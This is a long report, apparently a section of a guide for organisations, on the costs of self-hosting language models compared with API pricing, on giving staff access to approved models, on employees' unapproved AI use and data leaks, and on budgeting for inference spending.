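The number of tokens processed per second depends on both the hardware and how often requests arrive. Patil criticises Pan and colleagues, along with most online calculators, for treating it as a fixed property of the hardware. To measure the effect of request rate, Patil ran three open-weight models on H100 GPUs, each at two levels of numerical precision and seven request rates, making 42 runs. Every request contained 512 input tokens and asked for 256 output tokens. Patil discarded the first 100 requests in each run and measured the next 500.

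The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, show the effect. Patil used Azure's price of $6.98 an hour for one GPU.

| Requests per second | Share of maximum output | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 40% | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
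| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |
| 200 | 100% | $0.31 | 3.7 seconds |

The cost per request falls as traffic rises because a GPU can work on many requests together. It has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but a single read can produce the next token for every request in progress. The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request takes (Little's law). If one request arrives per second and each takes about two seconds, the GPU works on about two at a time, though it could handle hundreds for the same hourly price.

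One request a second over an eight-hour day is 28,800 requests, or about six from each of 5,000 employees. To keep the GPU at 85 per cent of its maximum, each employee would have to send about 144 requests a day. Agents could generate that many, but people typing questions into a chat window probably would not.

A company that rents a server continuously also pays for it on nights and weekends. A month has about 730 hours, of which about 176 are working hours, so a company that uses the server only during working hours pays about four times as much per token as one that uses it equally heavily around the clock.

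Patil's other models had the same cost curve. Between the lowest and highest request rates, the cost per token fell by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3, depending on the model and precision. On the older A100 GPUs, it fell by a factor of 7.0 to 11.4. The cost per token still fell at higher request rates when Patil tested irregular arrivals or prompts of mixed lengths.

Some evidence suggests that organisations often underuse their GPUs. IntuitionLabs cites a study of more than 20,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, in which over 99 per cent ran below 60 per cent utilisation. A separate academic survey reported typical utilisation between 25 and 50 per cent. These studies measured how busy the chips were, but Patil warns that monitoring software can show a GPU as busy while it produces few tokens, so companies may be getting an even smaller share of the possible output.

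In the company blog post *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil, who works at the insurer GEICO, draws on the results to recommend considering self-hosting for steady, high-volume work and buying tokens for work that comes in bursts. Patil compares self-hosting to renting a car, which makes sense for a long road trip but not for one visit to the shops.

Patil's measurements also suggest that Pan and colleagues underestimated what their hardware could do. Patil got up to 2,347 output tokens a second from two A100s running Mixtral 8x7B, while Pan and colleagues assumed 220 for gpt-oss-120B on the same hardware. The models differ, but both run faster than their size suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral uses 12.9 billion and gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion, according to LLM Stats.

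At 2,347 tokens a second, and with two input tokens for each output token, the $30,000 pair could replace about $18,600 of GPT-5 use a month and pay for itself in seven weeks, before staff costs. To save that much, the company would need to process 4.5 billion tokens a month, about 32 times what Pan and colleagues assumed. Because they assume full use, they make self-hosting look too cheap for a company with little work. They also assume a low speed, which makes it look too expensive for a company with a lot of work.

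### Latency limits and shared machines

The lowest costs in the Llama table come with waits that people would find annoying. An organisation that promises quick answers has to keep some capacity free, which raises the cost per token.

Patil tested an example latency limit in which the first token had to arrive within 0.3 seconds for 99 per cent of requests, and each later token could take no more than 0.05 seconds, also for 99 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B met this limit at 25 requests a second but not at 50, so its lowest cost within the limit was $0.37 per million output tokens, 18 per cent above its minimum without the limit. Mixtral, at its higher precision, met the limit only up to 10 requests a second, which raised its cost from $0.87 to $1.67.

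Whether a company should pay for that speed depends on the work. The invented bank could summarise its loan files overnight, when nobody would notice a four-second wait. A coding assistant that paused for four seconds at each step would waste an engineer's time, which costs far more than the GPU.

Patil's prices for single-GPU models also assume somebody else uses the rest of the machine. The rented server had two GPUs and cost $13.96 an hour, but Patil included only one GPU in Llama's price. A company that rents the whole server and leaves the second GPU idle would pay double Patil's figures, or $15.20 at one request a second and $0.74 at 25 requests a second.

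Adding GPUs to one copy of a model can also raise the cost per token. When Patil ran Mixtral on four A100s instead of two, the rent doubled but maximum output rose by only a third, so each token cost 50% more. A company that needs more capacity may spend less per token by running a second copy of the model on another pair of GPUs.

Prompt length also affects the cost per output token. Patil gave two models 4,096-token prompts and asked for 1,024-token answers. At 25 requests a second, each output token cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much as with short prompts. At one request a second, the longer requests cost less per output token because they used GPU capacity that would otherwise have been idle. The bank's loan files are about ten times as long as these prompts, so the bank would need to take its own measurements.

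### Comparing with the right API price

Patil compares the cost of self-hosting with the price of an API's output tokens alone. But API customers also pay for input, and Patil's requests contained two input tokens for every output token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so each million output tokens would have cost $21 with input included, instead of $15.

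Patil reports that Mixtral at one request a second cost $15.25 per million output tokens, more than Sonnet, but Mixtral was cheaper once the comparison includes input. Patil suggests that counting input would favour the API, but this is true only if the cost is averaged over all tokens, and the paper does not measure the cost of self-hosting that way.

The comparison with Sonnet is doubtful in any case, because Patil chose the three models to represent different designs, not to match the quality of the best commercial products. A company that can use Llama 3.1 8B for a task should compare it with the cheapest API model that can also do the task. OpenAI's smallest current model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. With Patil's mix of tokens, that comes to $0.70 per million output tokens. Llama costs $0.79 at 10 requests a second and $0.37 at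 25. On a dedicated server, Llama costs $0.74 at 25 requests a second, slightly more than Luna, excluding engineers' pay.

Pan and colleagues set out to include only models that score within 20 per cent of the best commercial ones. But Llama 3.3 70B, which has the shortest payback period of their medium models, averages 57 per cent on their benchmarks, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5. An open-weight model that gives more wrong answers needs more checking and correction, which the formula leaves out unless the company adds that work to the running cost.

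Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares two Claude models on a coding test. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but it averaged $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting, while Opus 5.5 averaged $12.82 at its "Max" setting for nearly the same score. A company should therefore work out how many tokens the model it plans to host would need for the job, because an open-weight model that reasons at length could need twice the expected hardware.

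### A large organisation at late-2026 prices

A single team could reach the volume in Pan and colleagues' case, so the case shows little about a large employer. Suppose an organisation with 50,000 staff uses 20 billion input tokens and 10 billion output tokens a month. This is about 35 short requests per person each working day, or fewer agent tasks.

The organisation considers running gpt-oss-120B on servers with eight H100s each. IntuitionLabs prices each server at $250,000 to $320,000. Patil did not test gpt-oss-120B, so the calculation assumes it runs as fast as Mixtral at its lower precision, which produced about 5,300 output tokens a second on two GPUs within the latency limit. One server could hold four copies of the model and produce about 21,200 tokens a second. That covers the average of 15,800 the organisation needs during working hours, and it buys a second server for busy periods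 and breakdowns.

At $300,000 each, the two servers cost $600,000. Electricity, including cooling and other overheads, adds about $1,900 a month. Two engineers cost about $45,800 a month at IntuitionLabs' figure, which brings the running cost to about $48,000 a month. Assuming only two engineers is optimistic because an on-call rota needs at least four people, though they could share their time with other work.

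The API bill depends on which model the organisation would otherwise buy. Franzen lists prices for the Claude models, and the trackers *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) list prices for OpenAI's November releases.

| Model bought instead | Input / output price per million tokens | Monthly bill | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $560,000 | 1.2 months |
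| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $280,000 | 2.6 months |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $140,000 | 6.5 months |
| gpt-oss-120B on Amazon Bedrock | $0.15 / $0.60 | $9,000 | Never |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $7,000 | Never |

The large savings in the first three rows come mainly from using a cheaper model, since these rows compare an open-weight model from 2025 with some of the best models of late 2026. If gpt-oss-120B passes the organisation's tests, the organisation could buy it from Amazon for $9,000 a month and save nearly as much without hosting it. The engineering team at LegalZoom, an online legal services company, saved money this way by sending everyday coding work through a gateway to open-weight models that other companies host. The team paid between a seventh and a third of what a premium model would have cost.

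To beat Amazon's price, the organisation would need a far larger workload. With the purchase price spread over three years, each server costs about $9,300 a month, including electricity. If staff keep it at the highest throughput its latency limit allows throughout working hours, it replaces about $12,100 of Bedrock tokens a month. That leaves $2,800 per server towards engineers, so the organisation would need 17 such servers, processing about 680 billion tokens a month in total, to pay for two engineers.

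The result changes if the servers run day and night. Two servers would then cover their own costs and those of both engineers if they stayed about 64 per cent busy. A company that reads millions of scanned documents might have enough work for this, though an API supplier may also discount work that can wait until night.

Cloud providers can charge so little partly because they spread these costs more widely. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a very large cloud company spends $1.17 an hour to own and run an H100. In the example above, the purchase price and electricity come to about $1.59 per GPU-hour, and the two engineers add $3.92. If the same engineers looked after 160 GPUs instead of 16, they would add only 39 cents. Providers also serve many customers, whose busy periods do not all coincide.

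Newer chips widen the providers' advantage. NVIDIA's *What is the current cloud accelerator pricing landscape for LLM inference* (2026) puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120B on the company's B200 chip at two cents per million tokens. This figure is a vendor's best case and assumes very busy machines, but it suggests that providers of hosted open-weight models have room to cut prices.

An organisation that needs a model closer to the leading ones would have to buy more servers. One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights fill 35 GPUs, needs five of these servers, so two copies cost $3 million. Running them costs about $101,000 a month, including four engineers and electricity. Compared with the monthly bill of $280,000 for Opus 5.5, the organisation would break even in about 17 months, provided the two copies could handle its traffic. It would have to test that, because Patil's speeds come from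 much smaller models.

Large models are expensive to self-host even on rented servers. MLOps Community's *The Affordable AI Agents* estimates that GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, would cost $88,804 a month on three rented servers with eight A100s each, plus one or two engineers. The managed service in the same comparison cost much less.

### Discounts and the mix of tokens

Many organisations pay less than list price for API use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge half price for batch requests, which they can process later. If the organisation in the example could send all its work to GPT-6.2 Sol in batches, its bill would fall from $140,000 to $70,000 and the break-even time would rise from 6.5 to 27 months.

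Suppliers also discount cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and does not have to process again. GPT-6.2 Sol costs 10 cents per million cached tokens instead of $2. The discount matters most for agents, which send the same instructions and documents at every step.

The software firm Managed Code published a bill for 4.87 trillion tokens, of which 77 per cent were cached input and only 3.4 per cent were output. It paid about $276,000, or less than six cents per million tokens. At the same rates, the same number of tokens in Pan and colleagues' mix of one-third fresh input and two-thirds output would have cost almost seven times as much.

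Caching repeated text can also cut the cost of self-hosted models, but the saving depends on traffic. When Patil sent requests that shared their first 200 tokens, caching cut the cost by 20 to 22 per cent on a fully loaded GPU. It made almost no difference at 10 requests a second or fewer, because the GPU already had spare capacity.

Other charges favour self-hosting. OpenAI adds 10 per cent for access through its FedRAMP-authorised service, and Amazon and Microsoft charge 10 per cent more for GPT-6.2 Sol when the customer restricts processing to the United States. A 10 per cent surcharge would raise the example organisation's monthly bill from $140,000 to $154,000, and self-hosting would break even about a month sooner.

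### Price changes after the purchase

The break-even formula assumes that the API price stays the same throughout the payback period. In September 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol for $4 and $20. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Sol on September 22 at $2 and $10. The new model also scored better on benchmarks.

Suppose a company bought the same two servers for $600,000 to avoid a bill of $100,000 a month for the older model. After running costs of $48,000, it saved $52,000 a month and expected to break even in just under a year. After six months it had recovered $312,000. Then the model's price halved, which cut the avoided bill to $50,000 and the monthly saving to $2,000. At that rate, the company would need another 12 years to recover the remaining $288,000.

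A 50 per cent price cut reduced the saving by 96 per cent because electricity and engineers cost as much as before. The company cannot get its original $600,000 back, so it should now compare what the servers will save with what it could get by selling them. It could also install a better open-weight model, if one fits on the servers, and use it for work that it currently sends elsewhere.

Prices can also rise. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) noted that Google planned to end its introductory price for Gemini 4 Argon on December 1 and charge $4 and $20. A buyer who based the calculation on the introductory price would have underestimated the bill that self-hosting could avoid.

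### Measuring before buying

A company that already uses an API can take most of the inputs from its own records. It needs the number of fresh, cached and output tokens for each hour, because a monthly total does not show how much capacity the busiest hour requires. Engineers at Fin, Intercom's customer-service AI, measured traffic in tokens per second because requests can vary widely in length. They then estimated how many reserved servers they would need for their existing traffic. On AWS, they found reserving servers in advance could cost a half or a third as much as renting them on demand.

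Engineers can then replay a sample of that traffic on a rented machine and record how fast the machine runs while staying within their latency limit. According to Modular's *Inference cost*, AWS listed a server with eight H100s at about $47.76 an hour in October 2026. A 40-hour test would cost about $1,900, a small sum to spend before a $600,000 purchase.

Reserving capacity from a supplier carries the same risk of paying for idle machines. The UNC School of Medicine tested reserved-capacity and pay-per-token endpoints for its research teams and found that the reserved ones generally cost much more.

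## Giving staff access to an approved model

After approval, engineers must connect the model to the organisation's login system, managers must decide who gets a licence, and somebody must choose which documents and systems the model can access. Poor choices can leave staff with an approved tool that they cannot use for their real work.

### Accounts and licences

Large organisations usually connect an AI tool to single sign-on, which lets employees open many applications with one work login. The staff directory confirms who the employee is and which groups they belong to, and the tool gives them the matching rights. If a bank's credit analyst moves to marketing, an administrator changes their group in the directory and they lose access to loan files. Without single sign-on, somebody has to remember to close each account separately, and a former employee whose account is missed might be able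 to read old chats for months.

With subscriptions, managers also have to decide who gets a licence. They can start with volunteers, who are likely to use the tool, but good results from enthusiasts may lead managers to expect too much from everyone else. Giving everyone a licence avoids that problem, but the organisation then pays for people who never open the tool. A 2026 telephone survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, found that 38 per cent of workers had an employer that offered an AI tool (Bitkom, 2026). Eleven per cent of all workers had access but did not use the tool, which is 29 per cent of those with access.

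Managers can reassign idle licences if the contract allows it, but they should first ask why people aren't using them. Some may have had no training. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025). About 65 per cent had some support from their employer. Of these, 81 per cent had access to tools, but only 45 per cent had training and 41 per cent had published policies or guidelines.

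### The gateway and its logs

Besides routing requests, an AI gateway lets an organisation enforce its rules in one place. When an analyst at the bank asks for a summary, the loan application sends the request to the gateway with the analyst's identity. The gateway checks whether the analyst's group is allowed to use that model with loan data, and it can also search the text for forbidden items such as card numbers. It then adds the bank's API key, a kind of password that identifies the bank to the supplier, and forwards the request. When the answer arrives, the gateway records the analyst's identity, the model used and the number of tokens, so the bank can also enforce spending caps.

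Because the gateway holds the key, developers don't need copies that they might leave in a personal project. Engineers can also cut off one faulty application without stopping the others. But every application now depends on the gateway, so a fault there stops all of them. When a supplier introduces a new feature, such as a better way to upload files, staff may also have to wait until the gateway's engineers support it.

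The gateway can show each employee only the allowlisted models that their group may use, but it controls only the requests that pass through it. Employees can still open a chatbot in a browser or on their own phone, so some organisations also block public AI sites on their networks. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, adds that staff can reach AI through features built into business software, which are harder for the organisation to see.

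Engineers also have to decide how much of each conversation to log. The full text helps investigators reconstruct a leak or an agent's mistake, but it also gathers confidential material from every department and lets managers read what staff asked. A company could log the user, time, model and token count for ordinary chats, and keep the full text only for agents. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack) found that managers and works councils cooperate over AI in some firms and clash in others. A company that wants to keep prompts should therefore raise this with its works council well before the launch.

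### Connections to documents and systems

A model cannot reliably answer questions about a bank's lending policy unless somebody supplies the policy. Engineers usually do this by building a search index of internal documents. When an employee asks a question, software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

The search should return only documents that the employee is already allowed to open, but existing permissions are often wrong. A salary spreadsheet left open to the whole company may go unnoticed among millions of files, but once the search is running, anyone who asks about pay could receive it. The model may also quote outdated documents, such as a lending policy that a bank replaced two years ago. Correcting permissions and removing old files can take longer than connecting the model to the documents.

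Agents also need an identity in each system they use. If an agent logs in as the analyst, the bank cannot tell from its records which of them changed a file. If the agent has its own account with access to every loan file, an analyst could ask it for a file that they are not allowed to open. It is safer to give the agent its own account but let it open only the files that the analyst using it can open. Engineers can start by giving the agent read-only access and later let it make changes that a person confirms. They should require confirmation only for important changes, because people who get requests every minute soon approve them without looking.

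### How JPMorganChase widened access

JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, first barred staff from outside tools such as ChatGPT, according to Emerj, an AI research company. It then opened its internal platform, LLM Suite, in stages. Fortune (2024) reported in July on a memo that gave many asset and wealth management employees access to the platform and suggested they treat it as a research analyst. By August more than 60,000 employees had access, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war* (2024).

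JPMorganChase's LLM Suite gives staff access to models from outside developers. It started with OpenAI's technology and later added Anthropic's, so the bank could offer a second developer's models without asking staff to learn another application. The bank trained staff by having them use the tool. Its *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) attributes the tool's growth partly to demand from employees and counts 200,000 users within eight months of launch. Emerj puts that at about two-thirds of the workforce. A later summary by CeFPro Connect, a site for finance professionals, reports that 250,000 staff had access and about half used it daily.

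Most of these people began with a tool for drafting text, finding ideas and summarising documents. In June 2025, almost a year after the launch, the bank was still working on connections to more of its internal data and on agents. By widening access before finishing those connections, the bank gave staff a useful tool early and could add the riskier functions later. The published figures do not show whether employees stopped using outside chatbots.

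### Approved tools of little use

Staff can remain on an old model after their organisation approves a new one. Engineers often fix the model version an application uses to keep its behaviour stable, so switching to a new model requires someone to change the setting and repeat the tests. Platform teams may also hold changes for scheduled updates. JPMorganChase refreshes LLM Suite every eight weeks, according to CeFPro Connect, though a refresh may not include a new model.

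Suppose a platform adds models only once every eight weeks, and the developer releases a new one every 70 days. A new model waits 28 days on average, so staff have the newest one 60 per cent of the time. If each model must first pass a one-week review, this falls to 50 per cent. The delay may not matter for routine emails, but a programmer who has the newest model at home will notice that the one at work is worse.

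Missing company data can matter more than which version of a model staff use. Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 software engineers for *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*. More than half rated the tools' inability to grasp a whole project as very or extremely challenging. Some of this is a weakness of the models, but one respondent complained that assistants saw only part of the code and missed its links to other files. Connecting assistants to more of the codebase could help with that. Half also considered outdated information a serious problem, and keeping staff on an old model makes it worse.

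Few employers adapt models to their own data. *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026), from Germany's employment research institute IAB, reports that among German establishments using generative AI, 90 per cent use generally available models, 16 per cent have bought models trained on their own data, and 6 per cent have developed their own. These figures don't cover document search, so some of the 90 per cent may have connected a general model to their files. But only 45 per cent had spent money on generative AI in the previous financial year, which suggests that many relied on free tools.

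Limits on data can also make an approved tool impractical. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, lists several limits that employers set: access only for certain departments, training before use, and a maximum confidentiality level for documents. A confidentiality limit could rule out nearly everything a legal department handles, even if it hardly affects a marketing team.

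At the bank, an analyst takes two hours to read a loan file. If checking the model's summary takes half an hour, the analyst saves an hour and a half. If the rules also require the analyst to spend an hour removing names and account numbers by hand, the saving falls to half an hour. Removing them makes sense if the supplier might keep or misuse the data, but if the bank has already negotiated a contract that covers customer records, the rule undoes much of the benefit the contract was meant to provide.

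### Three German organisations

*Between Policy and Practice*, by Neumann and colleagues, is a study of how staff deal with such rules. Between March and May 2025 the researchers interviewed 17 people at three German organisations and read internal documents on AI. The interviewees were software developers, product owners (who decide what a team should build) and coaches who help teams organise their work. The paper uses invented names for the organisations.

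"Dinoco" is one of the world's largest car makers, and the four interviewees there worked at a software site with about 450 staff. Senior managers and the compliance department chose the tools and preferred established suppliers. The company licensed Microsoft Copilot through its existing Office 365 agreement and also provided GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Compliance approval was a bottleneck. Under an informal agreement, developers used ChatGPT without approval in their "private time".

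The rule on ChatGPT was unclear. The paper describes it as unapproved at Dinoco but also as "not explicitly regulated", so some staff may have thought it was not forbidden.

The second organisation, "Gray Matter Technologies", is a software firm with about 150 employees, six of whom the researchers interviewed. It had much more detailed rules. A written guideline sorted tools by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, managers had to approve each tool, and an internal expert group assessed requests for new ones. The firm kept an allowlist, but employees managed their own accounts and had to check the list themselves. If nobody had assessed a model, they could request an assessment or look for another model. Some employees worried that they would have to justify an experiment that produced nothing.

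ChatGPT was the most widely used tool at this firm too, although the firm had not approved it. The guideline required at least two training sessions a year, but interviewees either had not heard of them or said the sessions covered only the guideline itself.

Another of the firm's rules required two independent, authorised people to review anything AI produced and approve it by email before anyone could use it. Neumann and colleagues judge this unworkable. They did not time the reviews, but a rough calculation supports them. If ten developers each accept 20 pieces of AI-written code a day, and each of the two reviewers spends three minutes on a piece, the reviews take 20 hours a day, a quarter of the team's working time. The firm could instead have somebody review each finished change to the software, as many teams already do with code that people write.

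The third organisation, "Insight Inc.", is a consultancy with eight employees and no formal approval process. It paid for ChatGPT, but staff sometimes used private accounts for sensitive topics to keep that data separate. A security officer would probably want them to use the company account for those topics, because a private account lacks the protection of the company's contract.

The study is too small to show how common these problems are, and all three organisations work under German and EU rules. None of the interviewees worked in compliance or security, so the study describes the bottleneck from the perspective of people waiting for approval. The researchers did not measure how long approvals took, how much work was lost to delays, or whether any data leaked. The delays may have harmed Dinoco less than the complaints suggest, since its developers described AI's effect on their productivity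 as modestly positive or even neutral.

### Compliance and company size

Felder and colleagues found a similar conflict between compliance and speed, and related it to company size. Before their survey, they interviewed 18 practitioners, from junior developers to chief technology officers. Those at larger companies described strict data rules that banned public models and required internal tools. Smaller companies also worried about leaking intellectual property but lacked the infrastructure to host their own models.

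The survey, which ran from April to August 2025, gives this picture some support. At companies with 10 to 99 employees, 93 per cent of respondents used AI to generate code at least weekly, compared with 31 per cent at companies with 1,000 to 9,999 employees and 50 per cent at those with more than 10,000. Use was therefore higher in the largest companies than in the group below them, although Felder and colleagues describe it as falling with company size. The groups are also small, and the 93 per cent represents about 14 people out of 15.

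The survey does not show that compliance caused the difference. Large companies may have older, more complicated software, on which AI tools work less well. Felder and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample may not represent German software engineers.

About 35 per cent of respondents at both medium-sized companies and the very largest used Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, but none of the 29 at companies with 1,000 to 9,999 employees did. This result is particularly hard to interpret. Felder and colleagues suggest that the largest companies can afford private infrastructure, while medium-sized ones use Ollama as a cheap way to meet compliance requirements. But a developer can install Ollama on a laptop in minutes, so some respondents may have been running models without their employer's knowledge.

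Large employers are also more likely to support their staff in using AI. In the survey by Giray and colleagues, 83.5 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than 2,500 employees received such support, compared with 24.7 per cent at those with ten or fewer. The approved tool at a large company may therefore be better than the one at a small firm, but the large company's engineers may have less freedom to use other tools.

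### How common unapproved use is

Estimates of unapproved use vary widely because surveys define it differently. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how AI tools enter German workplaces. It uses 9,410 usable interviews from the second half of 2024, weighted to represent German employees. Only about a third of those who used AI said their employer had introduced their main tool.

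The others had started using their main tool on their own initiative, which did not necessarily break a rule. Many employers have no rules on AI. heise's *Shadow AI in companies is increasing significantly* reports that 23 per cent of German companies had such rules in 2025, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Bans seem rare in Denmark, where only 6 per cent of workers in 11 highly exposed occupations faced one in 2024, according to RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

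Other surveys cover secrecy or broken rules more directly. Bitkom asked companies whether their staff used private AI tools for work (*Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI*, 2025). *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on work computers, cites a global 2025 survey of 48,000 people. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a survey by the software company PagerDuty.

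| Source | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, 2026 | Workers using AI without their employer's knowledge | 12% of those who use AI at work |
| Bitkom, 2025 | Companies that know or suspect that staff use private AI tools | 42% of companies |
| *Detecting Shadow AI* | People who have used AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% |
| Udinmwen | Office workers who have used banned AI tools for work | 66% |
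| Arntz and colleagues | Workers whose main AI tool did not come from their employer | About two-thirds of AI users |

Bitkom's 12 per cent probably understates rule-breaking. Some people won't admit secret use to an interviewer, and an employee whose manager knows about the tool may still put forbidden data into it. In the survey of 48,000 people, 61 per cent had avoided revealing when they used AI. Bitkom's figure comes from only 265 AI users, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 8 and 16 per cent.

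The 66 per cent figure may be too high for workers in general, since it covers only office workers and comes from a company that sells software. It may also count people who have used a banned tool once together with those who use one every day. Lee, reporting on the same survey, gives 72 per cent for companies with 1,500 or more employees and 60 per cent for smaller ones. The rate may be higher at large companies because they have more bans.

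Bitkom's survey of workers also suggests that many employers know their staff use outside tools and tolerate it, even allowing for some dishonest answers. In the survey, 48 per cent of workers used AI at work, but only 27 per cent used a tool their employer provided, so about 21 per cent relied entirely on other tools. Only about 6 per cent of all workers used AI without their employer's knowledge.

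A company could use network records to count visits to public AI sites before and after it opens an approved tool. These records would not depend on what staff admit, although they miss use on personal phones. The company would still need to know what staff entered, since asking a chatbot to explain a public law carries much less risk than sending it a customer's file.

### Strict rules or leaking data

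Widespread unapproved use may mean that the rules are too strict. People usually use these tools for ordinary work such as drafting, summarising and checking code, and at Dinoco and Gray Matter Technologies the official route was slow or awkward. Neumann and colleagues argue that a ban without a practical alternative only leads staff to use the tools informally, which may increase the risk. The same happened at FinCo, the financial firm that made staff seek approval even for its safe internal chat tool.

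Unapproved use can also cause the data leaks that the rules are meant to prevent. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned in *Caution* that it had received several reports of staff sharing patients' or customers' data with chatbots. In one case, an employee of a telecoms company had entered a file containing customers' addresses. According to Computable, the authority found that workers often used chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules.

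A year later, the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven discovered that its staff had uploaded personal data to public AI tools. According to Lintermans, a marketing blogger, files from a 30-day sample included CVs and youth services records. The municipality blocked ChatGPT and similar sites, asked OpenAI to delete the files, and limited staff to Copilot within its own systems. *AI in the Workplace*, a law firm's article (Westhoeve, 2026), attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

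*Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which one in five organisations had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI, and breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use. AI alone may not explain that difference, because organisations that cannot control which chatbots their staff use may have weak security in other ways.

The two explanations are compatible, because whether staff may use a tool and what data they may put into it are separate questions. Eindhoven's staff should not have put young people's records into a public chatbot, however useful the answers were. But if they wanted help summarising long files, a ban alone would have left them with the same work and the same reason to use a public chatbot. The municipality addressed both problems by blocking public sites and keeping an approved tool, Copilot, available, provided that Copilot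 can do the work.

Staff may keep using outside tools if they think the approved one is worse. Dinoco and Gray Matter Technologies both supplied Copilot, but people still used ChatGPT. Before tightening the rules, an employer could ask staff which outside tools they use, for what tasks and with what data. It would get more honest answers if it promised not to discipline anyone for what they report.

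## Budgeting for inference and controlling the bill

Once staff have access to a model, the organisation has to pay for their use of it. Two people with the same licence can run up very different bills, and suppliers change their prices every few months.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Developers keep cutting the price of a given level of ability. On July 24, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* quotes Anthropic as saying the model came close to Fable 5, then six weeks old, "at half the price". Its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newest Fable model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version.

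Customers have bought enough extra tokens to cancel out the savings from a lower average price. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks spending by American customers of Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. In the latest month, the average price per million tokens fell 21 per cent, yet AI spending rose 1.65 per cent. If both figures describe the same purchases, customers used about 29 per cent more tokens than a month earlier (1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29). List prices may have fallen by less than 21 per cent, because the average also drops when customers send more cached text or use smaller models.

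Growth over the past year was much faster. According to PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026), token spending by Ramp's customers rose 20.7-fold between June 2025 and July 2026. Ramp published that figure while launching a product to control such spending, and some of the growth may come from new customers.

A simple formula shows how the bill can rise while prices fall:

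monthly bill = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

If the price halves while each of the other three terms rises by half, the bill goes up by 69 per cent (0.5 × 1.5³ ≈ 1.69).

Agents, which resend earlier text at every step, use many more tokens per task than chatbots. OpenAI measured token use among its own staff as they moved from chatbots to its coding agent, Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median user's output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. These employees work for the company that makes the tool, so use elsewhere has probably grown more slowly.

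Reasoning tokens add to the output, and long documents add to the input. Some suppliers also charge a higher rate for long prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doubles the input price for any prompt above 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70, while one of 280,000 costs $5.60.

Many customers also choose expensive models. Kharazian found that the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October, up from 67.7 per cent a month earlier. If a company moves to the newest model at every release, its bill may never fall, even though models as good as last year's are now cheap.

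Agents running around the clock do not seem to explain much of the growth. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of weekly token use by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The pattern fits this, but an automated system that answers customers' emails would also be busiest on weekdays.

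### From flat subscriptions to metered use

Usage-based billing charges customers for heavy use, which the supplier absorbs under a flat subscription. Willison, a developer, estimated in June that he used about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI while paying each company $100. Large companies can no longer buy flat subscriptions of this kind.

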